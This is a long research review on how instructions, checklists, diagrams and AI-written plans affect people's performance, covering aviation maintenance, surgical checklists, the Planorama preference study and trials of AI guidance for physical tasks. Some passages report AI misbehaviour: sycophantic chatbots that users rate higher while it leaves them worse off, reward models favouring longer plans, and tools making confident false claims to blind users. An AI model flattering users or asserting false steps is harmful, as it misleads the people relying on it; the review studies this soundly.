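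AI models also have trouble repairing errors in tasks they carry out themselves. *SecondChance* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks in which an error had already occurred. For most models, telling the agent where the error occurred made no difference, while a repair plan helped more. The agents acted alone, but a chatbot that has given someone a wrong step faces a similar problem. If the person reports only that the step failed, the chatbot may build on the wrong step instead of undoing it.

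A chatbot could therefore include state checks and notes on common errors in its first answer, and ask the reader to report what they see if a check fails. Before giving a new step, it should find out what the reader has already done, especially if they may have tried their own fix. The first answer also has to include warnings, because the photos may already be gone by the time the reader reports the problem.

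## Wording, pictures and checklists

Most experiments on instructions have used software or laboratory devices, where people can undo nearly any mistake. But a mechanic who misreads a maintenance card may damage an aircraft, and a surgical team that forgets a step may harm a patient. Research on this kind of work supports some of the findings from software manuals. It also shows that a lot depends on how people use the instructions.

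### Controlled language

A controlled language is a version of an ordinary language with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. Aircraft manufacturers write maintenance documents in one called Simplified English, which TechScribe's *AECMA Simplified English* describes as a set of writing rules and a dictionary of permitted words and their meanings. For example, one maintenance document used "Do-Not-Operate identifier" for the card mechanics hang on a control lever that nobody should touch, and the Simplified English version calls it a "Do-Not-Operate tag".

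Some technical writers felt that the rules of Simplified English kept them from giving instructions in the most obvious way. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette therefore tested it on working mechanics and published the results in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996) on maintenance research. They used four real workcards, the sheets that tell mechanics how to do a job. Boeing had written all four in its older style and later rewritten them in Simplified English. Two were easy, and the other two were difficult, with average sentences of 17 and 19 words and many more passive verbs.

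The 175 mechanics came from eight airline maintenance sites across the United States. Each received one version of one card and answered about 20 questions on what its instructions were and where they appeared on the card.

| Share of answers wrong | Older style | Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| All 175 mechanics | 18% | 14% |
| 157 native speakers of English | 17% | 15% |
| 18 non-native speakers | 31% | 13% |

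Simplified English made no real difference on the easy cards, but on the difficult ones it cut errors by at least a third, to 11%. Similarly, Shubert and colleagues had found that it helped 127 engineering students only on the more complex of two procedures. Writers can therefore expect the most benefit from simplifying hard texts for people who read English as a second language, and little from simplifying texts that are already simple.

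The result for non-native speakers is striking but is based on only nine people per version. The overall improvement also fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis, which adjusted for age.

A larger limitation is that the mechanics answered questions and did not repair anything. Misreadings don't always lead to faulty work. In a later study of aircraft maintenance, described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), people reported that they usually caught language errors well before anyone made a maintenance error. Fewer misunderstandings should still save time and reduce questions, but faulty repairs will probably fall less than wrong answers do.

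The mechanics also rated the cards on 15 scales, including one for the simplicity of the English. Simplified English made no overall difference on any scale, even though it helped some readers considerably. Each mechanic saw only one version, so none could compare the two. A developer who collected only these ratings would have concluded that the rewriting didn't help.

The mechanics' opinions of the layout were also misleading. Chervak and colleagues tried a new layout, which had no effect on errors, and the mechanics preferred the old one. In an earlier study, inspectors preferred the new layout after using both kinds of card for a real task on an aircraft. The old cards in that study were worse, which may explain the difference, but Chervak and colleagues also suspected that people judge a layout differently after using it for real work than after a short test.

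A chatbot could follow the most useful rules of a controlled language, such as using one name for each part, without adopting its whole dictionary. If step 2 of a plumbing repair refers to a "valve" and step 5 to a "tap", a beginner can't tell whether they are the same part. Using one name doesn't make the instructions any worse for an expert.

### Diagrams for assembling things

Even when parts are named consistently, a reader still needs to know which way round to hold a panel. Furniture makers usually show this in diagrams, and Heiser, Phan and colleagues at Stanford University studied what makes such diagrams work. Their paper, *Identification and Validation of Cognitive Design Principles*, describes experiments on how people produce, judge and understand assembly instructions. People put together a TV stand using only a photograph of the finished product, then made instructions for somebody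 else. Other people rated these instructions, and some people built the stand from them.

The experiments suggested several principles for diagrams. People think of an object as a few significant parts with smaller ones attached, so each diagram should add one significant part, along with its screws. Readers do better with a diagram that shows the action than with one that shows only the result. An action diagram shows the new part separated from the rest, with arrows or lines marking where it goes. The new part and the place where it attaches must both be visible. The object should stay the same way up from one diagram to the next unless turning it is necessary.

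*Designing Effective Step-By-Step Assembly Instructions* (Agrawala, Phan and colleagues, 2003) describes a program that applies these principles. The program starts from a three-dimensional model of the object and chooses the order of assembly and the drawings together. Choosing them separately can fail because a physically possible order may hide the joint the reader needs to see. For instance, if a cabinet's side panels go on before its inner shelf, there may be no outside view that shows the shelf clearly.

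Heiser and colleagues then compared the program's instructions with the manufacturer's and with highly rated hand-designed ones. On average, the program's instructions reduced assembly time by 35% and errors by 50%. This is better evidence than a comprehension test, because people had to build the furniture. However, the comparison used only one simple piece of furniture. The sets of instructions also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which principle helped most.

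Adding one significant part per diagram also fits Zacks and Tversky's advice to organise steps by the large parts of an object.

Some of the principles also apply to steps without pictures. A chatbot explaining how to build a bookcase can say which way up the panel should lie, name the edge that faces the reader, and have the reader attach parts early if later panels will hide them. An AI-generated drawing could replace some of those words if it shows the holes in the right places.

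### Two ways to use a checklist

Someone who has done a task hundreds of times doesn't need it explained, but can still forget a step. Richard Gross and the editors of *Flight Safety Digest* describe the checklist as aviation's classic answer to this problem. A pilot who is distracted or tired may forget an item, so a crew member reads the items from a document.

In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) describe two ways to use a checklist. With a do-list, the crew reads an item, carries it out, and moves on to the next. With the challenge-and-response method, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads each item aloud, and another checks the control and answers with its setting.

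A do-list relies less on memory, but if an interruption makes the crew skip a line, nothing later in the procedure brings them back to it. Crews who work from memory and then go through a checklist get a second chance to catch what they missed. If they forget one item in 100 and the checklist catches nine out of ten of those, only one item in 1,000 remains undone. But a pilot who has set the flaps on every flight for ten years may answer "set" out of habit without looking, in which case the checklist adds almost nothing.

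A crew can also skip the checklist. In 1987 an airliner crashed on takeoff from Detroit and killed 156 people. The crew had not extended the flaps. Better typography would not have helped, because they had not gone through the taxi checklist, which included that step. NASA later commissioned research on checklists. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) reports that the researchers found problems with the physical design, but also social reasons why pilots misused or ignored checklists.

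The same list can't work well as both instructions and a final check. Someone replacing a kitchen tap for the first time can't work from memory and needs full steps to follow. Someone who has replaced several may only want a four-item check before turning the water back on: both hoses tight, the drain connected, the old washer out, a bucket underneath. A chatbot could give the first person both, with the short list placed just before the step for turning the water back on, when a mistake could flood the cupboard.

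### The surgical checklist

The best-known test of a checklist comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed patients in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The checklist has the surgical team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud that it has done certain things, but doesn't explain how to operate. Before the cut, for example, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

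In an earlier study, deaths after surgery fell by almost half when hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and in 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist was introduced with three months afterward at 101 hospitals, and found hardly any change in deaths.

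| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Operations without an overnight stay | About 10% | About 61% |

The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario. After adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured fall was real, about 60 lives were saved per 100,000 operations. But three earlier before-and-after studies, taken together, had found a 43% lower risk of death with a checklist, and an effect that large should have been easy to see in more than 200,000 operations.

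One explanation is that Ontario's teams often ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after the first few months. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial that such figures were not believable, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by about three quarters for patients whose checklists were fully completed and did not fall for the others. However, teams may find it easier to complete a checklist when an operation is going well, so much of that difference probably comes from which patients got the full checklist.

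The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the WHO study, each hospital had a local leader and support from management. The researchers told each local leader where care had fallen short, sent a training video and visited in person. Ontario required no team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals had some special programme or teaching of their own. Most Ontario hospitals also used a Canadian version of the checklist, though results didn't vary much by version.

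The WHO study may also have overstated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, so a paper covering only those six could have made the checklist look effective.

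Finally, Ontario may have had less to gain from the checklist because most of its operations were low-risk, or the gain may not have shown up in its records because hospital billing and discharge data are a poor way to count complications. Deaths are harder to miscount, though, and Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths even among emergency patients, more than 4% of whom died. A reply published by Longwoods, written partly by people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, objected to the study's methods and conclusions.

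Results from individual hospitals in the WHO study help weigh these explanations. One hospital had less than a tenth of the patients but accounted for over a third of the total fall in complications. There, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Three of the eight hospitals had to change where they gave antibiotics, because patients waiting on a ward often got them too early or too late. A checklist item can prompt such a change, but someone still has to reorganise the work.

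At another hospital, 94% of patients received all six of the safety measures the researchers tracked, both before and after staff began using the checklist. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may explain the drop, but staff may also have taken more care because they were being observed, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Neither study had a control group. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties began using the WHO checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Overall deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been due to chance. Because the order was random, a general improvement over time is a less likely explanation for the results. So the checklist can probably reduce complications when a hospital introduces it with care, but a government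 can't count on that result just by requiring hospitals to report that they use it.

An AI-written procedure that works well in a supervised test may work less well in ordinary use. Participants who have to read every line and know that someone is watching resemble the WHO teams more than a person at home who skims the answer while doing the task. An execution test should let people skip, skim and improvise as they normally would. It should also record which checks they carried out and whether they finished.

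## Plans people prefer and plans that help them

The aircraft mechanics whose ratings did not reflect the benefit of Simplified English had each seen only one version, but chatbot training relies on people choosing between two answers. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people making such choices pick the more helpful instructions.

### The Planorama experiment

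The researchers built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of AI-written plans. Half were maths word problems, and the rest were trivia questions that require several facts in a row, such as how many stars are on the national flag of the person married to the singer of "Wrecking Ball".

Each question had two plans from the same language model, and four models from 2024 shared the work. The researchers asked the models to vary the plans in strategy, detail and number of steps, and not to reveal any answers. One plan for the flag question went roughly like this:

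1. Find the performer of the song.
2. Identify the performer's spouse.
3. Find out which country the spouse is a citizen of.
4. Count the stars on that country's flag.

Most participants first saw a question with both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random. It showed one step at a time, and people could enter a result for each step before moving on. They had three minutes and could use a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. They earned coursework credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 most accurate and fastest people got another $50, so they had a reason to choose carefully and try hard.

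Random assignment meant people often had to follow the plan they had rejected, so the researchers could compare how well people did with preferred and rejected plans. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions (attempts to answer a question by following a plan). They counted a plan as more helpful if people who followed it were more often right on their first try and took less time.

### Separating the plan from the person

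Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. Each plan therefore had different users, and one plan might look better only because better solvers happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of the people taking the exam from the same set of answers. They treated each question together with one of its plans as an exam item. The chance of a correct answer is then:

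P(correct) = sigmoid(discrimination × (skill − difficulty))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When a person's skill equals the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and it rises as skill exceeds difficulty. Discrimination determines how steeply the chance rises. If discrimination is 1, someone whose skill is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. If discrimination is 2, the same person has an 88% chance, and someone one unit below the difficulty has a 12% chance.

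Suppose plan A has a difficulty of 0 and plan B a difficulty of −0.5, so B is easier to use, and both have a discrimination of 1. If people with a skill of 1.5 happen to get plan A, about 82% of them will succeed. If people with a skill of 0.5 get plan B, about 73% will. Plan A would look better on a simple average, but a model that accounts for how these people did on their other questions can show that plan B is better.

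The researchers used a similar equation for how long people took when they answered correctly, and both equations share one estimate of difficulty. The estimate includes the difficulty of the question, which is the same for both plans, so the plan with the lower estimate is more helpful.

Discrimination also shows which plans only skilled people could use. The second plan for the flag question had much higher discrimination than the first. Its first step was to find a song by a known artist that matched the release timeline of "Wrecking Ball", a confusing way to ask who performed it.

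### How often each signal picked the better plan

Balepur and colleagues tested four signals that developers could use instead of watching people follow plans. The first was which plan most people preferred. The second was the score from each of six reward models. For the third, they asked GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, which plan would help a person more. The fourth was the success of an AI agent, also built on GPT-4o, that carried out the same plans with similar tools. Random guessing would pick the more helpful plan 50% of the time.

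| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 52% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 56% |
| AI agent's own success | 57% | 63% |

The reward models matched people's preferences somewhat better, 53% to 67% of the time, which is unsurprising because most such models are trained on preferences. They picked the plan that worked better for the agent only 35% to 43% of the time, worse than guessing. In trivia, this may be partly because the models scored plans with more steps higher, and the agent did worse with those plans.

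These results depend partly on combining accuracy with speed. When the researchers looked at time alone, people preferred the faster maths plan 61% of the time. When they looked at accuracy alone, people preferred the plan that led to more accurate answers 50% of the time. People can see how long a plan is but can't easily see whether it will lead them to the right answer. For most household repairs, getting the right result matters more than having a short plan.

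People were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they preferred. This is evidence against the idea that people disagree about which plan is best because different plans suit different people. If that were the reason, each person should have done better with the plan they had picked for themselves.

### What people went by

Balepur and colleagues tested whether simple features of the text could predict which plans people prefer. People favoured shorter plans and plans with fewer steps, and in trivia also those that repeated words from the question. Together, five such features accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's preferences in maths and 14% in trivia, compared with 37% and 58% of the variation in AI models' preferences.

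The same features accounted for none of the variation in how much plans helped with maths and 5% with trivia, where shorter plans were slightly more helpful. Repeating the question's words did not reliably help in either subject.

The researchers also read all 129 pairs in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One pair was for a problem that asks how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, including 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. The popular plan worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other plan divided first to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 and 10 and divided the remaining 9 points by 3. Everyone who used this second plan got the right answer on the first try, compared with 30% of those who used the popular plan. The researchers think people preferred the popular plan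 because it followed the familiar advice to add up before dividing.

Other faults appeared only when people used the search tool. One question asked which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. One plan had people find the country in a single search, and one person ended up on an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it succeeded.

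The researchers examined 100 failures by people and the AI agent when using the least helpful plans. Most happened when a person or the agent carried out a correct step badly. For example, one plan told people to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and someone counted six letters instead of seven. Such mistakes may have been common partly because the prompts for the maths plans forbade explaining how to do the calculations. A plan that spelled out the name letter by letter, or gave people a way to check the count, might have prevented the miscount.

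It can also be hard to tell whether the plan or the reader is at fault. The researchers blamed one failure on a person who entered 81.78 instead of rounding it to 82. That number fits a question that asked for the average percentage of popcorn kernels that pop in three bags. One plan for that question had people divide the total number of popped kernels by the total number of kernels, which gives 81.78%. The other had them average the three bags' percentages, as the question asked, which gives 82%. If this was the question, the better plan would have produced the right answer without rounding.

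### How much could be noise

Preferences score poorly in the table, but even a perfect judge of plans would not have scored 100%. The researchers had only about seven executions per plan (4,388 in total), so their own label for the more helpful plan is often wrong.

Suppose one plan gives people a 90% chance of success and the other an 80% chance, and seven equally skilled people try each. The better plan will have more successes about 55% of the time and tie about 27% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the label will identify the better plan about 69% of the time. The paper also reports averages of eight to nine executions per plan, but nine would raise that figure to only 72%. Reaching 95% would take nearly 70 people per plan.

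Someone who always picked the better plan would therefore agree with the label only 69% of the time. Someone who picked it 65% of the time would agree with the label in about 56% of cases (0.65 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.31), which was the agreement rate for people's preferences in trivia. By the same calculation, their 52% agreement in maths corresponds to picking the better plan about 55% of the time, and the agent's 63% agreement in trivia corresponds to picking it about 83% of the time.

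These conversions are only illustrative, because the real gap between plans varied from pair to pair and completion times gave the researchers more information than right and wrong answers alone. The conversions still show that a score in the fifties is compatible with some ability to recognise a better plan. With 150 questions per subject, each figure in the table has a margin of error of about eight points. The preference scores are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing or from the somewhat higher scores of the GPT-4o judge.

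The noise also weakens some of the explanations. If two plans were equally good and 85% of people succeeded with each, the success rates of two groups of seven would still differ by 14 percentage points on average. In some of the 129 pairs where people supposedly chose the worse plan, the two plans were probably equally good. A noisy label is also hard to predict from features of the text, so step count or wording may matter more than the regression suggests.

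The comparison between preferred and rejected plans is more reliable, because it pools executions from many questions and doesn't require knowing which plan in a pair was better. It makes a large benefit from getting the preferred plan unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. If people pick the better plan 65% of the time and the plans' success rates differ by 10 percentage points, people who get their preferred plan should succeed only 3 points more often than people who get the other one, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. Even in that case, a developer who trained a model on these preferences would have only a weak signal of which plans help.

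### How far the result extends

Balepur and colleagues report that people did better with the AI plans than without them, but neither this comparison nor the one for the AI agent is good evidence that the plans helped. The people without an AI plan had chosen to write their own, which takes time, and they may have differed from the rest in confidence or skill. The researchers had also selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan, so the agent was bound to do badly without one.

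The tasks were also unlike descaling a kettle or connecting a printer. The plans averaged about three steps, nothing could break, and the website let people try again after a wrong answer. The prompts asked for brief plans that would be quick to follow, so the two plans in a pair were often similar, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. Preferences may be more useful for telling a good procedure from one with a critical failure than for choosing between two decent ones. But developers need to make that finer distinction as models improve, because fewer of the answers they compare will be obviously bad.

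The models that wrote and judged the plans are two years old, and newer models may judge plans better. The finding about people is less likely to go out of date, since readers in 2026 are no better at predicting where a search will lead.

### Other gaps between ratings and results

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), found a similar gap with memory aids for vocabulary. Students' stated preferences matched what helped them learn in 51% of cases by one measure and 41% by another. A student's rating of a memory aid also did not predict how many attempts that student needed to learn the word.

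Programmers have a better chance of judging AI help because they can run the code to see whether it works. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes of coding tasks, with help from one of seven AI models or none. Two of the model types were different sizes of Code Llama, an open model from Meta.

| | Larger Code Llama | Smaller Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
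| Time per task, compared with no AI | 64 seconds less | 10 seconds more |
| Inline suggestions accepted | 5% | 9% |
| Rating for helpfulness, out of 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

People seemed to work faster with the larger model but liked it less. They complained that its inline suggestions were often irrelevant and that its chat version was slow. The differences in acceptance and in time saved over having no AI could both be due to chance, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Another measure from the same experiment fitted productivity better, since accepted suggestions from the larger model were more likely to remain in the program a minute later. People often accept a suggestion just to look at it, and whether they keep it depends more on how useful it is.

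People who rate an AI model after trying it may not be rating the quality of its results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six models to create an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a web page described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one. The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not the description. But how their opinions changed after using the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of the work had no measurable effect on that change.

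The grades behind this result are also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.3, the same as the raters' correlation with one another. Such noisy grades would make even a real link between quality and opinion look weak. Most people also can't judge how good their acronyms are, though they can tell whether a printer works.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations led people to rely more on an AI's predictions but did not improve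 their decisions.

Some preferences may reflect benefits that the researchers did not measure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. They clearly preferred having an AI facilitator, although it did not significantly increase agreement. Many liked its summaries, and making a discussion easier to follow has some value even if the group still disagrees. Learners in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) were overwhelmingly positive about AI feedback that produced small gains, but the paper suggests that some may have been polite.

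In other cases, the answer people like may leave them worse off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model that either tended to agree with them or did not. Those who used the agreeable model rated it higher for quality and trust, but were less willing to repair the conflict, by 10% after a live chat and 28% after a hypothetical one. An AI model can also be too agreeable when it writes a procedure, for instance by confirming that a repair is easy when the reader asks whether they can do it without turning off the power.

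### Judges and stand-ins

AI judges can also favour explanations that don't help people. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a faulty part in a circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities. AI judges had rated the researchers' AI-written explanations above hand-written templates from earlier experiments on other tasks. But in a trial of 144 people, those who read the AI explanations did no better than those who learned without any.

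A third group read short explanations by experts and also did no better overall. But among people who had done well on their first attempt, the expert explanations helped considerably and the AI ones did not. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main result, so it needs to be tested again in a new study. They suspect the AI explanations were too long for the task. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, so longer explanations could easily score well.

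In Planorama, the AI agent was the best guide to what helped people with trivia, but an AI model can also be a poor stand-in for a person. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used explanations to decide whether a human or an AI had written a text. An AI model acting as a participant was right 76% of the time, while real people did little better than guessing.

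The gap can matter a great deal in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what was wrong and what to do. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than people using a web search or any other source. Nature Asia (2026) reports that people often gave the chatbot incomplete information and simulated conversations failed to predict the difficulties real users had.

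### When ratings and results agree

Ratings and results do sometimes agree. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either difficult texts or versions simplified by an AI model. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for the originals, and found the task easier. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at almost 15 percentage points. The agreement was only partial, because readers also felt more confident about the simplified texts on biology and literature, subjects for which the researchers highlight no gain in comprehension.

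In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI model's help. Those who got its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 55.5% for those who got explanations by experts. The AI explanations also got the best ratings. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an AI tutor guided people to the right answer after a mistake. This took more of their time but helped them learn, and they reported more interest and less frustration than people who got other kinds of feedback.

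These studies test ratings less strictly than Planorama did. They show that a kind of help that worked better on average also got better ratings on average, but a developer who trains on preferences needs people to pick the better of two particular answers. Even if ratings were unrelated to accuracy, the most accurate of the four kinds of help with the law test would have had a one in four chance of getting the best ratings.

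The differences were also larger. People can more easily notice the benefit of an explanation that raises accuracy by 24 points than of a plan that raises it by a few. This may be why people's opinions predict what helps them well in some studies and barely at all in others, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Ratings probably also depend on what people know when they give them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations with the chatbot Claude. Conversations in which the chatbot risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell well below average when users had apparently acted on such advice, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not found out. Someone who has tried to fix a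 dripping tap will know within minutes whether it still drips, so their rating of the instructions should be more useful after the repair than before it.

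## People following AI instructions in physical tasks

Mistakes in physical tasks can take longer to fix than those in Planorama, where a wrong answer meant losing a few seconds and trying again. Someone assembling a shelf may fit a panel backwards, notice five steps later and have to undo screws to fix it. Researchers have watched people use AI guidance for this kind of work in only a handful of studies. These are hard to compare because they differ in who took part, what the AI model provided and what counted as finishing.

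### Assembling products by touch

In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people use AI tools to follow product manuals. Most used Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them. The app ran on GPT-4 during the study in mid-2025. They photographed the manual and the parts and asked for steps they could follow by touch.

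Each person had to assemble a 15-part desk organizer and a five-part ring light, and to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock. After the person tried to set each device, the experimenter introduced a fault, such as partly disconnecting the clock's power supply, and the person had to find it. The time limits were about four times as long as sighted members of the research team had needed.

| Task | Steps done correctly without help | People who finished |
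|---|---|---|
| Assembling the ring light | 48% | 1 of 7 |
| Assembling the desk organizer | 11% | None |
| Setting the timer | 11% | None |
| Setting the alarm clock | 0% | None |
| Finding the fault in either device | 0% | None |

Padma Reddy and colleagues write that no participant could complete the tasks independently, but one man, a former carpenter, finished the ring light with two minutes left. He also got three of the organizer's four steps right, while nobody else got any right.

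One error made every later step count as wrong. This strict scoring makes sense for the organizer, where a panel in the wrong place can stop the next one from fitting. It makes less sense for the alarm clock, whose manual began with a test mode. Someone who failed to start the test would have scored 0% even if they then set the alarm correctly.

Still, the AI tools' replies explain much of the trouble. About 80% relied on colours, printed labels or figures, even when people had explicitly asked for cues they could feel, and 64% contained a false claim made with confidence. One reply mentioned an AM/PM slider that the clock did not have, and people searched for it. Another included an instruction to listen for a click that never came. A false state check like this may be worse than none, because someone who did the step correctly may undo it.

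The tools also kept renaming parts. They called one piece of the organizer a "rectangular mesh", then a "shelf", then a "black panel", which the rules of a controlled language prevent. Many replies packed several actions into one step. People replayed such steps eight to ten times, and often still chose the wrong part or missed something important. With the ring light, several people also skipped steps or did them out of order because of pop-up adverts in the web manual, not because of the AI tools.

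Asking better questions did not help much. Experienced users who named the exact part and told the tool not to mention anything visual did no better than beginners who sent long, rambling messages. Photos of the product often made the answers worse, because the tool described the picture ("a person holding a timer") instead of answering the question. People spent 20 to 30% of their time asking again.

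When somebody asked for help, the experimenter gave instructions in a fixed pattern, based on earlier interviews with 15 other blind people. For each step, the experimenter first explained how to hold the product, then described how the correct part felt, where it went and how to check by touch that it was in place, and waited for the person to say "Next". People asked for clarification nearly 80% less often than they had with the AI tools.

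That comparison favors the pattern somewhat, because the experimenter could see the table, knew the product, and stepped in only after people had handled the parts for a while. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI model that follows the same pattern would do as well. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether people did worse with the tools than they would have with the manual alone.

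In *AssemblyLens* (2026), by contrast, all eight blind or low-vision participants completed both a chair and a shoe rack. But some left mistakes in the finished furniture, and one needed help on both pieces after ten minutes without progress. Padma Reddy and colleagues would not have counted those attempts as complete, so the difference in results comes partly from how the studies defined completion.

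### Getting further without finishing

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Assessors did not know which group the work came from.

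The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, so it was too small for the much lower rates they observed.

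The AI group tended to get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Results at different steps depend on each other, because only people who complete an early step can reach a later one, so a group that gets more people started will usually stay ahead. Under a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

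Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, although the AI group could ask several of the best models available. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some manual skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. They also point out that experts write the questions in most tests of AI models' knowledge. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group but got the materials right about as often.

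People also may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo. But on the one task where the researchers could check this, people who used AI more or uploaded more photos were not clearly more successful. That is weak evidence either way, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

Between week two and week eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the work itself probably doesn't explain the AI users' disappointment. This change in opinion fits the idea that people's ratings of advice are more useful after they have acted on it.

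The trial's tasks were harder than following a procedure because participants received a goal and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, and had to find the procedure themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot how to replace a bicycle chain gets the steps immediately, and many people have explained that task before. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and some participants never got far enough to attempt the later tasks. The trial is therefore better evidence of how AI helps beginners start difficult work than of how well people carry out a good set of steps.

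### Pictures of the reader's own workspace

If a demonstration teaches manual work better than text, an AI model could try to provide one. In *Guided Reality*, Zhao, Do and colleagues (2025) built an iPad app that draws instructions over the camera's view of a machine. A language model writes the steps and chooses one of five visuals for each: a highlighted part, a part in motion, a hand gesture, a tool being used or a timer. The app then places the visual where the reader has to act.

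Sixteen people tried the app on two seven-step jobs, cleaning an office printer's scanner and resetting a 3D printer. Each did one job with these visuals and the other with only a yellow arrow pointing to the right part. The written steps for each job were the same either way, so the experiment tested only the visuals.

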